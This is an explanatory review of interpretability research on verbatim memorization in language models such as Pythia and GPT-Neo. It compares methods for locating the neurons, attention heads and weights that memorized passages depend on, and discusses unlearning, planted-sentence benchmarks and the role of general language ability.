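- **Hard concrete** also trains masks but pushes them towards exactly 0 or 1, because in the end a neuron will be either on or off. During training it draws a random number *u* between 0 and 1 and computes *m̂*<sub>i</sub> = sigmoid[(log(*u*/(1 − *u*)) + log *m*<sub>i</sub>)/β], where the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β controls how sharply. It then stretches the result to run from −0.1 to 1.1 and cuts off whatever lies outside 0 to 1. A penalty discourages non-zero masks, and the score is sigmoid(log *m*<sub>i</sub>).

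Slimming and hard concrete, which come from network pruning, evaluate all the neurons together. Zero-out tests each neuron with the rest of the network intact, so it can miss neurons that compensate for each other's removal.

On one graphics processor, scoring the neurons for one passage in Pythia-6.9B took about 0.3 seconds with activations, 12 seconds with slimming, a minute with hard concrete, 43 minutes with integrated gradients and 8.5 hours with zero-out. Zero-out would have taken nearly six months for 500 passages, so the researchers left it out for that model.

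### Finding a planted sentence

For INJ, Chang and colleagues used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus. The models were trained on older data, so they could not have memorized these sentences. For each sentence, the researchers took a fresh copy of the model, picked a random 1% or 0.1% of the value vectors *v*<sub>i</sub> across all layers, and trained only those until the loss fell below 0.05. At that loss, the model gives each correct token a probability of about 95%.

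A method's recall is the share of the planted neurons that it finds:

recall = (planted neurons that the method selected) / (all planted neurons)

Pythia-6.9B has 524,288 neurons, with 16,384 in each of its 32 layers. Planting a sentence in 1% of them uses about 5,243 neurons, and a method that selects 1% of each layer also selects about 5,243. Hard concrete, one such method, found 36.8% of the neurons where the sentence was planted, or about 1,930, so about 3,300 of its selections were wrong. A random selection would have found about 52. When hard concrete was allowed to select 5% of each layer, it selected about 26,000 neurons, including about 4,000 of those where the sentence was planted.

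The table gives recall on Pythia-6.9B with a sentence planted in 1% of neurons.

| Method | Selecting 1% | Selecting 2% | Selecting 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | 36.8% | 55.1% | 76.4% |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 55.1% | 66.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 18.7% | 27.2% |
| Activations | 7.9% | 12.4% | 27.3% |
| Random | 1.0% | 2.0% | 5.0% |

All the methods did better when the researchers planted the sentence in only 0.1% of the neurons. Hard concrete found 46.4% of those neurons when it selected as many as held the sentence, although random selection became ten times less successful. Chang and colleagues suggest that the information is easier to find because it is more concentrated.

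The two pruning methods beat integrated gradients in all four models, usually by a wide margin. The ranking of the other methods is less consistent. On Pythia-6.9B with 0.1% planting, the activations method, which needs the least compute, outperformed integrated gradients at every selection size (34.0% against 29.3% at the smallest).

### Removing a naturally memorized passage

For DEL, the researchers collected 505 passages for which each Pythia model, given the first 32 tokens, could produce the next 48 almost word for word. Allowing small errors made the test less brittle than requiring an exact match. They excluded continuations with fewer than 16 distinct tokens to remove repetitive text such as "Go Go Go". For GPT2-XL, whose training data is not public, they gathered 105 passages by hand, including poems, speeches, licence terms and the signs of the zodiac.

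They then zeroed the selected neurons in every layer except the lowest, where zeroing neurons harmed recall of all the passages. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after they zeroed 0.5% of each layer's neurons in Pythia-6.9B, about 2,500 in all. Accuracy is the share of suffix tokens the model predicts correctly when given the true text up to that point. The last column gives the change in perplexity on ordinary text, which was initially 5.24.

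| Method | Target passage | Other memorized passages | Perplexity on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard concrete | −57.7 | −14.7 | 0.52 |
| Slimming | −48.7 | −11.3 | 0.58 |
| Integrated gradients | −32.3 | −4.9 | 0.37 |
| Activations | −26.8 | −8.1 | 0.45 |
| Random | −0.2 | −0.1 | 0.02 |

Every method found neurons that matter far more to the target than to the average other passage, but the losses across the other passages add up. With hard concrete, the model lost about 28 of the target's 48 tokens. It also lost an average of 7 tokens from each of the 499 other passages in the test set, about 3,500 in total. Some of the target's remaining tokens don't depend on memory, because a model that had never seen the passage would still guess some of them.

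Integrated gradients spared the other passages best, but it also erased less of the target, so it is fairer to compare the methods when they erase similar amounts. Removing the 0.1% of neurons chosen by hard concrete lowered the target's score by 29.2 points and the others' by 3.8, about the same as removing 0.5% by integrated gradients. The two methods were also roughly equal in GPT2-XL, but in the smaller Pythia model integrated gradients harmed the other passages less for the same amount of forgetting.

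Maini and colleagues' search in image classifiers penalizes neurons that other examples also need, but none of the five scores does. A neuron that helps the model recite text in general can therefore score highly for every passage, which probably causes some of the collateral forgetting.

Removing the neurons identified for one passage also damaged the model's memory of related passages. In GPT2-XL, removing those for one postal address damaged other addresses, and passages from poems, Shakespeare and the Bible interfered with each other. The neurons identified for the order of the zodiac signs overlapped with those for the order of the planets. Chang and colleagues suggest that hard concrete may be too imprecise to separate related passages, or that the model may use the same neurons for them. Some web pages collect quotations from many books and poems, so the model may have learned these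 passages together. DEL cannot distinguish between the two explanations because nobody knows where the model stores these passages.

The researchers also tested whether a single layer holds a passage. In GPT2-XL, they removed about 300 neurons chosen by integrated gradients, either 0.1% of each of 47 layers or all from one layer. Spreading the removals across layers erased much more of the target passage. When they chose neurons by the zero-out or activations scores, spreading the removals erased much more than even five times as many removals in one layer. The exception was the lowest layers, where removals also harmed the other passages. These results agree with Dankers and Titov's finding that no single layer holds the wrong labels in text classifiers.

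### What a planted memory can show

INJ is the only test in this section where the researchers know the right answer, but they know it less exactly than a reader might assume from the recall figures. They know which weights they allowed to change, but they don't know which of those the model uses to recite the sentence. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these weights may contribute nothing.

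Some of the neurons that the INJ benchmark plants probably contribute little to the memorized sentence. INJ changes only the value vectors, and a neuron's contribution to the output is *h*<sub>i</sub>*v*<sub>i</sub>. A planted neuron that stays almost inactive while the model reads the sentence therefore adds almost nothing, whatever its new value vector. A perfect method should leave that neuron out, but INJ would count this as a miss. Recall below 100% may be partly due to the benchmark, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute recall scores.

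The planted memory also differs from a natural one. The researchers trained a few thousand vectors on a single sentence, froze the rest of the model, and did nothing to prevent damage to its other abilities. During ordinary training, the model memorizes a passage while learning from billions of other tokens, and its keys and attention heads can change too. A method that finds the planted sentence may therefore be detecting an unusually crude change.

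INJ also cannot test whether models normally store memorized text in feed-forward neurons, because it puts the memory there. DEL does not settle this either, because it removes only feed-forward neurons, but attention heads also take part in recall. The large losses in DEL show that much of the recitation depends on the removed neurons, but not that those neurons store the text.

However, the pruning methods did best on both benchmarks, at finding planted neurons and at erasing natural passages. This would be surprising if natural memories had nothing in common with planted ones. The result supports using hard concrete to find a few thousand neurons that a passage depends on, but it gives much less support to the idea that those neurons are specific to that passage.

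## How a transformer recalls a memorized paragraph

The searches in the last section pick out neurons that a passage depends on, but they don't show what happens between the prefix and the recited text. Other researchers have followed that process through the network, looking for the prefix tokens that act as the cue, the layer where the memorized word first becomes recognisable, and the attention heads that carry information to it. Most found that the lower layers matter most, although one study points to the highest.

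### Completing an idiom

Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, studied idioms because general knowledge of English isn't enough to finish them. Any spillable liquid could follow "crying over spilt", so you need to have met the phrase to know that it ends in "milk". They removed idioms shorter than four words and those whose ending a model could guess from part of the phrase, such as "It's raining cats and dogs", where "cats" alone suggests "dogs". This left 814 idioms.

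Haviv and colleagues tested GPT-2 large, a language model with 36 layers, on idioms. It completed 392 correctly, and they counted those as memorized. They used the logit lens to read the model's provisional prediction after every layer, and tracked the word it finally chose. For memorized idioms, that word started at about rank 3,000 among the possible next words and climbed nearly to the top by layer 20, while its probability stayed below 0.1. In the remaining layers, its probability rose steeply to more than 0.6. The researchers call the first phase candidate promotion and the second confidence boosting. The phases were less distinct for idioms the model got wrong and for ordinary Wikipedia text, where the final probability was only about 0.2.

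Zeroing feed-forward neurons in the early layers, but not the upper layers, impaired recall. Haviv and colleagues think this suggests that the early layers store and retrieve the memorized phrase. But damage to early layers tends to harm everything that follows, so Chang and colleagues excluded the lowest layer from their deletion test.

The late rise in probability is also not unique to memorized text. In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) applied the logit lens to 32-token suffixes in 20 models from the Pythia, OpenLLaMA, StarCoder and OLMo series, all with public training data. They found that unmemorized tokens also gain probability slowly at first and then sharply in the later layers. Memorized tokens end up far more probable, but the sharp rise seems to be how these models produce any output.

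### The cue in the prefix

A memorized paragraph may run for dozens of tokens, whereas completing an idiom takes one word. In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied memorized paragraphs in GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They took 13,450 passages of 100 tokens from the Pile and gave the model the first 50 tokens of each. It recited the other 50 exactly for 442 passages. For comparison, they used 12,422 passages where it got at most the first 10 of those 50 tokens right.

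They replaced each prefix token in turn with a random one and let the model continue. One memorized passage is an invitation to subscribe to a newsletter called The D.C. Brief. Replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix, made the model get 45 of the 50 memorized tokens wrong. It wrote a different, mostly sensible text about the newsletter. On average, replacing tokens near the end of the prefix had a larger effect on the continuation, but in many passages, replacing one of a few distinctive words near the beginning could disrupt the whole recitation.

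The cue can also be short. Chen and colleagues measured how much of a 32-token prefix each model needs to recite the same suffix, and found that Pythia and StarCoder often needed half or less.

Memorized passages nevertheless withstood these replacements better than unmemorized ones. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model can easily switch to an equally likely paraphrase of an unmemorized text, whereas in a memorized text one token is clearly the most likely at each step. The opposite holds in image classifiers, which tend to favour a memorized wrong label only narrowly, so a fragile prediction isn't a general sign of memorization.

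When Chen and colleagues added random noise to the residual stream at the first layer, later layers partly undid the disturbance but recovered the original activations less well for memorized text. The researchers infer that recall relies on particular components. However, their measure compares activations, which can change somewhat before the output does.

### An attention head for rare words

Stoehr and colleagues next looked for the weights involved. For each passage, they computed the gradient of the loss on the 50 recited tokens with respect to every weight, then scored each matrix in each layer by its largest absolute gradient. Unmemorized passages had larger gradients overall, because the model assigns them lower probability. Memorized passages had a larger share of their gradient in the lower layers, and partly memorized passages fell in between.

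To find weights that affect the memorized text more than other text, the researchers used an objective with two parts:

−ℓ(memorized passage) + *D*<sub>KL</sub>(original model, changed model)

Minimizing the first part makes the memorized passage less probable. The second part measures how far the changed model's predictions have moved from the original model's on a batch of unmemorized passages. With this objective too, the value matrix in head 2 of layer 1 had the highest score. This matrix determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so this is the third head in the second layer.

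The researchers then ranked the tokens of each prefix from the rarest to the most common in the corpus and measured each head's attention to them when recitation began. Head 2's attention had a correlation of −0.97 with frequency rank. In the newsletter passage, it attended to "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email", while most other heads in the layer attended to punctuation and common words.

Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may summarise a paragraph as a set of its rare words and use that summary to look up the rest. This is plausible, since few passages share the same rare words. It is still a hypothesis, because the correlation shows what the head attends to but not what later layers do with it.

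On that account, the text itself could be stored elsewhere, which fits the results of one training experiment. *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that a small Pythia model with frozen attention heads could memorize about 40 tokens of a frequently repeated sequence, about 80% of what it memorized when all its weights could change.

### Unlearning a paragraph through a few weights

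To test whether the high-gradient weights matter, Stoehr and colleagues trained only the 0.1% of weights with the highest gradients for 10 steps on the two-part objective. This erased more of the memorized text than training all the weights did, and changed the unmemorized passages less. Training a random 0.1% failed. They also tried to overwrite each memorized continuation with the alternative that the model had produced after a single word changed. Training only the high-gradient weights worked about as well as training all of them, but overwriting was harder than erasing. Both were difficult to do without changing the unmemorized passages.

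The comparison with random weights is limited evidence of where the paragraph is stored. The researchers chose the weights that change the objective fastest, so adjusting them for a few steps was always likely to work better than adjusting random ones. Hase and colleagues had also shown that an edit can succeed where a fact does not appear to be stored. Because the control passages were all unmemorized, the experiment did not test whether erasing one paragraph spares the model's other memorized paragraphs.

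Activation patching, which the researchers ran as a further check, pointed to other components than the gradients did.

### Starting a recitation and continuing it

Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, asked whether a model uses the same circuit to start a recitation and to continue it. They also used GPT-Neo 125M, with 4,047 Wikipedia passages that it recites perfectly. They shortened each prefix until the continuation no longer matched the original, leaving the prefix one token too short to trigger the recitation.

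Suppose the memorized article about a Polish weightlifter has a full stop after "weightlifter", but the model, given the shortened prefix, prefers "who". This allows two comparisons:

- To study starting, the researchers paired the shortened prefix with a similar, unmemorized passage after which the model does predict the full stop.
- To study continuing, they paired the prefix plus the full stop with the same prefix plus "who", and looked at the token after that.

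They treated the model as a network of about 32,500 edges, each carrying one component's output to another's input. Using a fast approximation of activation patching, they scored each edge by how much the result changes when its signal comes from the other member of the pair. They then searched for the smallest set of edges that reproduced at least 85% of the effect of swapping every edge. The share reproduced is called faithfulness.

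The smallest circuit for starting had 141 edges and the smallest for continuing had 14. Those sizes depend heavily on how the researchers measured success. With other measures, the circuit for starting had from 332 to 5,614 edges, or up to 17% of the model. Lasy and colleagues were themselves suspicious of the 14-edge result. One possible reason it is so small is that the paired texts in the second comparison differ only in their last token, so a few edges that carry that token forward may be enough.

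The two circuits were not interchangeable. Swapping the 141 edges for starting a recitation also stopped the model from continuing one. Its accuracy on the next memorized token fell from 97% to 13%, the same drop that swapping every edge caused. Swapping the 14 edges for continuing reproduced only 41% of the effect on starting. A larger continuing circuit, also with 141 edges, reached 73%, so size alone does not explain the difference.

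Lasy and colleagues then tried both circuits on other kinds of text from the Pile. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model predicted the next memorized token.

| | GitHub code | Enron emails | Common Crawl web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the memorized path | 77.6 | 86.4 | 90.5 |
| After disrupting the 141 edges | 9.3 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| After disrupting the 14 edges | 10.2 | 20.5 | 4.5 |
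| Off the memorized path | 9.9 | 19.6 | 5.2 |
| After restoring the 141 edges | 50.0 | 51.5 | 47.4 |
| After restoring the 14 edges | 31.5 | 22.8 | 23.8 |

Disrupting either circuit stopped the recitation in every kind of text, but restoring one brought it back at most about half the time. The researchers conclude that preventing recall generalizes across kinds of text better than inducing it does.

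However, much of the disruption may simply be damage to the model. On the web pages, swapping all the edges made the model predict its own preferred token 82% of the time. Swapping only the 14 edges stopped the recitation just as well, but the model then predicted that token only 18% of the time and usually produced a third token instead. When the researchers replaced the signals with zeros or averages, the model hardly ever produced either expected token in the continuing task. The circuits therefore depend on the matched pairs used to find them.

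The comparison for starting recitation also has a problem, because the signals that promote the full stop come from passages the model has not memorized. The circuit may handle the ordinary choice between ending a sentence and extending it, which recitation also requires.

Lasy and colleagues found it easier to stop a recitation than to induce one. They see a conflict with Stoehr and colleagues, who found memorized text harder to disturb than unmemorized text, but the two findings compare different things and can both be true. To explain their result, Lasy and colleagues suggest that a small trigger circuit sets off recall while the text itself is spread widely through the network, and that safeguards might do better to target the trigger. The unlearning tests that Stanford AI Lab reported show a risk in targeting the trigger, because a model that no longer responds to the original prefix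 may still recite the passage from a slightly different one.

### Switching off attention in the highest layers

Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), in *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the emphasis on low layers. They disabled attention in one layer at a time, in two GPT-Neo models and four Pythia models with 1.3 to 12 billion weights. They did this by making every token attend only to itself, so the layer still processed each token but moved no information between positions. Zeroing the attention output would have made the model produce gibberish.

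Disabling attention in roughly the last quarter of GPT-Neo 1.3B's 24 layers greatly reduced recall of memorized text but hardly changed scores on five tests of reasoning and language, which in some cases rose. Disabling attention in early layers harmed general ability. Menta and colleagues conclude that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorization.

They support this with a bound on how much the intervention can change a layer's output for the last token:

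‖*v*<sub>self</sub> − *v*‖ ≤ (1 + ‖*W*‖) *M* (1 − α) + error

Here *v* is the normal output, *v*<sub>self</sub> is the output when tokens attend only to themselves, and *W* is a linear approximation of the feed-forward block. *M* is the largest distance between the last token's vector and any other token's, and α is the share of the last token's attention that goes to itself without the intervention. If α is close to 1, the intervention changes little. Each later layer can multiply the change by up to (1 + ‖*W*‖)(1 + α), using its own *W* and α, so a change in an early layer can grow more.

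This explains why disabling early attention can do more damage, but the explanation isn't specific to memorized text. A mild disturbance is enough to break a verbatim recitation. If each token independently had a 98% chance of staying correct, only 36% of 50-token suffixes would be entirely correct (0.98<sup>50</sup>). A multiple-choice test is more forgiving because the right answer only has to score higher than a few others. Menta and colleagues also counted matching tokens individually, which reduces this problem, but a model generating freely may diverge after one wrong token and get the rest wrong.

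So the result doesn't show that deep attention stores the text. It may show that disturbing late layers does little harm to the model's other abilities. That could still help a developer who only wants a model to recite less, as long as someone with access to the weights can't switch the attention back on.

### How the memory forms in training

The studies above start from a finished model. Eichin and colleagues followed memorized sequences through the training of Pythia, and split each change in a sequence's loss into contributions from the different sources of the weight update. These sources are the individual training sequences in the batch, momentum from earlier batches, and weight decay. The contribution of a source is

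−‖Φ‖ · ‖*u*‖ · cos(Φ, *u*)

where *u* is that source's share of the update and Φ is the gradient of the sequence's loss, averaged along the straight line from the old weights to the new ones. The averaging makes the sum exact. Take a single weight with loss θ², which an update moves from 2 to 1. The gradient at the start is 4, which predicts that the loss will fall by 4, but it really falls by 3. The average gradient along the way is 3, which gives the right answer.

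The formula separates three influences on memorization. ‖Φ‖ is the sensitivity, or how strongly the sequence's loss reacts to changes in the weights. ‖*u*‖ is the size of the update. The cosine is the alignment, which is positive when the update moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on the sequence. Because the researchers' simulated updates leave out momentum, the split is exact for those updates but only approximate for Pythia's real training.

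In Pythia-1B, sensitivity and update size changed similarly for memorized and unmemorized sequences. Memorized sequences differed in how well each one's own update helped the model predict it. This self-alignment was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls.

The loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, both within the first 1% of training. By step 10,000, the model correctly predicted more than 80% of the tokens in memorized sequences. Its score on a test of basic English grammar levelled off at around the same time, so it was memorizing text while still learning the language.

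When Eichin and colleagues split the contributions by layer, they found that memorized sequences were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where self-alignment was also highest. Among layer types, self-alignment was highest in the feed-forward blocks, at roughly twice the level of the controls. The damage that other training data did to recited sequences was also concentrated in layers 0 to 3. All these quantities were spread across the whole network but peaked in the lower layers.

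To check that the scores identify weights that matter, the researchers zeroed the weights that contributed most to memorizing their 64 sequences. They left out the input embeddings, where zeroing weights damaged the model's general predictions as fast as it removed memorized text. Using scores from the first 2,000 steps of training, zeroing 0.02% of the weights in Pythia-1B removed nearly all verbatim recall. With scores from later in training, zeroing 0.002%, or about 20,000 weights, was enough. The loss on control text rose by less than 0.1 in these smaller interventions, and the method worked in models of up to 2.8 billion weights. Like Stoehr and colleagues, they did not test memorized sequences other than those they used to choose the weights.

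Most of the zeroed weights were in attention layers, even though self-alignment was highest in the feed-forward blocks. This could be because the feed-forward blocks hold most of the content and a few attention weights are needed to retrieve it, but the experiment doesn't establish that.

### One head in small models

Early in training, an update on one recited sequence also tended to lower the loss on the others, largely through the attention heads in the lower layers. Eichin and colleagues took this as a sign that the sequences share machinery. They zeroed the heads in the three attention layers where the effect was strongest, one head at a time. Zeroing most heads made little difference, but without head 0 of layer 0, only 5 recited and 1 recollected sequence out of the 64 remained extractable in Pythia-1B.

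A head that dozens of unrelated texts need is unlikely to store any of them. It is also not dedicated to recitation, because the loss on control text rose by about 0.25, raising perplexity by about 28%. Zeroing individually chosen weights had a much smaller side effect.

The result holds for Pythia models of up to 1 billion weights. The same search found no single head with this effect in models of 1.4 billion weights or more. The researchers suggest that larger models have a more refined mechanism with several copies. They also note that memorized sequences help each other in higher layers as models grow.

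The comparison by Chen and colleagues supports this. They replaced one head at a time with the average of the other heads in its layer and counted how many recited tokens changed. Replacing a head in the lowest layer changed about 15% of the tokens on average in OLMo-1B, but only about 5% in OLMo-7B. They also listed the most important 20% of heads for each kind of training text, such as code, patents or emails. The heads that appeared on every list numbered 2 of 128 in Pythia-1B, 1 of 1,024 in Pythia-6.9B, and none of 1,440 in Pythia-12B.

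In most of the models with 7 billion or more weights, the lists of heads for two memorized passages of the same kind of text overlapped by more than 80%, measured as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on either. For two different kinds of text, the overlap was usually between 14% and 25%, compared with 11% for random lists. Larger models therefore seem to use partly separate heads to recite code and prose. This may be why disabling one head no longer stops all recitation, but removing several still could. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), a study of Pythia-2.8B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT2-XL, reports that pruning redundant heads suppresses verbatim recall.

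The important heads were mostly in the early and middle layers, but their distribution depended on the model family. Pythia models of different sizes had very similar profiles, as did successive OLMo generations. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, differed most from the rest. The location of important heads in one family may therefore be a poor predictor of their location in another.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the few heads shared by all kinds of text serve memorization itself. They replaced heads only while the model was reciting memorized passages, so those heads may be just as important for ordinary text.

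## How far verbatim recall depends on general language ability

Two hypotheses could explain why a model needs some of the same heads and neurons to recite a passage and to write ordinary text. In the first, particular weights store the passage, and general language ability only helps to read it out. A developer could then find those weights and delete the passage with little damage to the model's other abilities. In the second, the model has no weights set aside for the passage and rebuilds it token by token with features it learned for ordinary language modelling, so deleting the passage means damaging those features.

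In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Jing Huang, Diyi Yang and Christopher Potts argue that verbatim recall depends on general language ability. Their evidence, which includes the Harry Potter and unlearning experiments that Stanford AI Lab describes, shows that this dependence is heavy, but it doesn't rule out a small store for each passage.

### Training a model with and without a passage

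To separate memorization from good guessing, Huang and colleagues used a method they call sequence injection. They took a partly trained version of Pythia and continued its training twice. The control model saw only the original data. The treatment model saw the same data in the same order, except that they replaced under 0.04% of it with new passages, repeated at regular intervals. If only the treatment model can recite a new passage, it must have learned the passage from the injected copies.

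The new passages were 100 texts of 256 tokens, published after the Pile was compiled. They included news articles, research papers and code in recently released programming languages. None shared more than 50 consecutive characters with the Pile. The researchers also shuffled the tokens of each passage to make a second set with the same vocabulary but almost no structure.

They measured memorization by prompting the model with every stretch of 8, 16, 32 or 64 tokens from a passage and letting it generate 64 more. The memorization length is the longest run of correct tokens that any of these prompts produced. This method detects memorized passages that a single fixed prefix would miss.

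### Texts that only look memorized after one exposure

Some texts that language models recite seem to occur only once in their training data. Huang and colleagues sampled memorized sequences from Pythia-6.9B and estimated how often each occurred in the Pile. About 94% occurred at least once per 5 million training examples, or roughly 20 times in the whole corpus. They then read through the other 6% and sorted them into four kinds:

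| Kind | Share | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 54% | Text with a fixed form whose variable parts are usually in the prompt | Code that reads a named variable, followed by matching code that sets it |
| Variation | 21% | A common text with different spacing, punctuation or wording | A Bible verse in an unusual layout |
| Induction | 17% | A repeating or counting pattern | Rows of rising numbers |
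| Composition | 8% | Frequent patterns combined by a rule in the prompt | Medical abbreviations, each followed by its full name |

Some passages that a model seems to have memorized from one occurrence were memorized from many near-copies, which an exact search doesn't count. The model can reproduce most of the others with little memory of the particular text. Stanford AI Lab's example is a list of liver-enzyme abbreviations that occurs once in the Pile. A version of the model saved before training reached that text could already write it out word for word.

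Huang and colleagues also tested single exposure by putting a new passage into one batch of training data, training for 200 steps and measuring the memorization length every 10 steps. The length peaked 25 to 100 steps after the exposure, probably because the optimizer carries part of each update into later ones. With 128 examples per batch, Pythia-6.9B reached an average memorization length of about 12 tokens (± 3.7) for ordinary passages and 5 (± 1) for shuffled ones.

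Real training gives a single text even less influence. Pythia's batches held 1,024 examples of 2,048 tokens, about 73 times as many tokens as in the test, and its learning rate was about half as high. Huang and colleagues therefore think it extremely unlikely that a model of this size or smaller could memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure. They did not test larger models.

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) also found that passages were easier to identify as training data when they had been repeated more often. It used pairs of models trained from scratch. Only one model in each pair was trained on extra book passages, biographies and test questions, inserted up to 256 times each. The researchers measured how well standard detection methods could distinguish the inserted passages, taken from little-known books, from similar passages the model had never seen. For an 8-billion-parameter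 model trained on 500 billion tokens, the best method had an AUC of only 0.545 after one copy, where 0.5 is guessing. It reached 0.813 after 16 copies, and another method reached 0.996 after 64.

Verbatim recall of a text takes more copies than detection does. In the model version trained on 100 billion tokens, Wikipedia passages had a lower loss after 4 copies, but exact recitation began to differ only at 16. A single copy still raised accuracy on three sets of test questions. When the researchers inserted texts only during the first quarter of training, the final model did not retain them.

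### Reciting a text that the training data lacks

Retraining a model without the texts it memorized is a stricter test of whether it needed to see them. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models on 33.6 billion tokens and collected the 50-token sequences that each could complete exactly. The model with 1.6 billion weights could complete 151,598 of them. They then deleted every exact copy from the data and retrained the models, which still completed up to 40% of the sequences.

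For each surviving sequence they looked up, the researchers found near-duplicates in the training data that the exact filter had missed. When they deleted any stretch that shared even five consecutive tokens with a memorized sequence, about 1% of the memorized sequences survived, and these were increasingly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. So the models could recite a text they had never seen, but usually only if they had seen something very similar. A whole family of near-copies may therefore share the same stored information, and a method that deletes one of them would have to delete what they share.

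Liu and colleagues also made models recite texts that the models had seen only in damaged form. They fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on 2,000 copies of a recent text, each with about half of its tokens replaced by random ones, and the model then completed the original word for word. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the work on unseen sequences with a 1.5-billion-parameter OLMo model, which completed 74.4% of them verbatim.

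These results make it harder to say how many rare texts are truly memorized. Prashanth and colleagues' recollection group may include some templates and near-copies that their simple rules missed. But guessing is unlikely to explain the whole group, because Eichin and colleagues found that training on rare recited texts improved recall of those texts more than it did for comparable controls.

### Better models memorize longer passages

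If recitation relies on general language ability, more capable models should memorize more. Huang and colleagues injected the same passages into Pythia models after 1,000, 10,000 and 80,000 steps of training, and the later versions memorized longer passages. The 2.8-billion-parameter model also memorized more than the 160-million-parameter one, although it saw each passage 20 times and the smaller model 40 times.

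A better model predicts a passage more accurately to begin with, so it has less left to learn. But later versions also memorized longer stretches of the shuffled passages, where grammar and meaning are little help. Huang and colleagues suggest that models may learn a general way to store arbitrary strings from the web addresses, identifiers and digits of π in their training data. If so, training can improve a model's ability to memorize a text without improving its knowledge of that text.

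In most cases the models memorized shorter stretches of shuffled passages than of ordinary ones. The gap narrowed when Huang and colleagues injected the passages five times as often, especially in the smaller model. They take the gap as evidence against the idea that a model recalls a text through a unique identifier, since shuffled text has more unusual combinations of tokens.

Yet shuffling doesn't change which tokens a passage contains, so the test doesn't show whether rare words help. Other experiments suggest they do. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) describes a model with 20 million weights, trained on more text than it had room to memorize. Texts with the rarest words were typically the most memorized, and 17 of the top 20 contained tokens from languages such as Japanese, Chinese and Hebrew. The model could recite one Japanese sequence from a single token.

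Bordt and Pawelczyk planted three kinds of strings in their model's training data and measured how easily someone could detect that the model had trained on them. Rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by model-written text and then random tokens. Rare words may make a good cue, as the attention head that Stoehr and colleagues found suggests, while a random order gives the model more to learn at every step.

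### Which recited tokens depend on the prefix

Huang and colleagues used activation patching to ask which tokens in a recited passage the prefix controls:

1. Run the model on the prefix and the tokens it has recited so far, and note the next memorized token.
2. Choose one prefix token and one layer, and replace the residual stream there with the one from a random text in the Pile.
3. Check whether the model still produces the memorized token. Repeat with other random texts, and let *p*<sub>l</sub> be the share of runs in which it does at location *l*.
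4. Repeat for every prefix token and layer. The dependency score of the recited token is 1 − min<sub>l</sub> *p*<sub>l</sub>, so it is high if replacing the state at even one location reliably changes the token.

(The paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum, but only the minimum fits its statement that the first recited token always scores 1.)

When Pythia-160M recited 50 injected sequences, the share of tokens that depended on the prefix fell as the recitation went on. Pythia-6.9B showed a similar pattern on texts from the Pile. Many of the tokens that did not depend on the prefix seemed to follow from grammar or punctuation, such as a closing bracket after an opening one. Tokens in sequences with no clear structure depended on more of the prefix, especially on its rarer tokens.

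Most of the tokens that did depend on the prefix depended on states in the middle layers, where the model has already processed the words into more abstract features. This might explain why an altered prefix can still trigger recitation. Pythia-6.9B finished the opening sentence of the first Harry Potter book even with the house number in the prompt changed to ten or the street changed to Oak Street, but not with "proud" changed to "glad". Prompts with words replaced by similar ones triggered recitation more often than prompts with random replacements, but not reliably.

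Huang and colleagues conclude that no single state in the prefix holds the whole passage, and that the model may memorize only some tokens and fill in the rest with general ability. The first conclusion is well supported, but the second needs more care, because a token that doesn't depend on the prefix can still depend on memory. Once the model has recited ten tokens of a shuffled passage, those tokens can cue the eleventh. Also, the researchers replaced one state at a time, so if two prefix tokens carried the same cue, each would look unnecessary.

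The control model, which had never seen the passages, gives a more direct estimate. In a related experiment, it correctly predicted about 25% of 2,000 recited tokens. General language ability can therefore account for at least a quarter of the tokens, while the other three-quarters required something the treatment model learned from the injected copies.

### Swapping states between the two models

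Huang and colleagues then tested how much the prediction of those remaining tokens relies on mechanisms the control model already has. They gave both Pythia-160M models the same prefix and copied internal states from the treatment model into the control model. Copying states between the models makes sense only because they share a starting point and nearly all their training. As a check, they copied the residual stream after the last layer, and the control model produced the next memorized token 85% of the time.

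The copied states could make the control model produce one or two memorized tokens but almost never four. The researchers take this to mean that the memorized information is spread across tokens. But the method itself causes part of the drop. States copied from the last layer affect only the next token, because no later layer uses them, and the control model must produce the rest with weights that never learned the passage.

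To look at single layers, they compared three swaps. For a feed-forward block, these were:

- *p*<sub>none</sub>: copy the treatment model's other contributions to the layer, but leave the block to work on the control model's own input.
- *p*<sub>in</sub>: also give the block the treatment model's input, so that the control model's weights process it.
- *p*<sub>out</sub>: copy the output of the treatment model's block, which reflects the treatment model's weights.

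Each is the share of cases in which the control model produces the next memorized token. The researchers then calculated

*R* = (*p*<sub>in</sub> − *p*<sub>none</sub>) / (*p*<sub>out</sub> − *p*<sub>none</sub>)

Suppose the three shares are 10%, 30% and 50%. Then *R* is 20/40, or 50%, so weights never trained on the passage have half the effect of the treatment model's weights in that layer. The same calculation gives *R* for attention.

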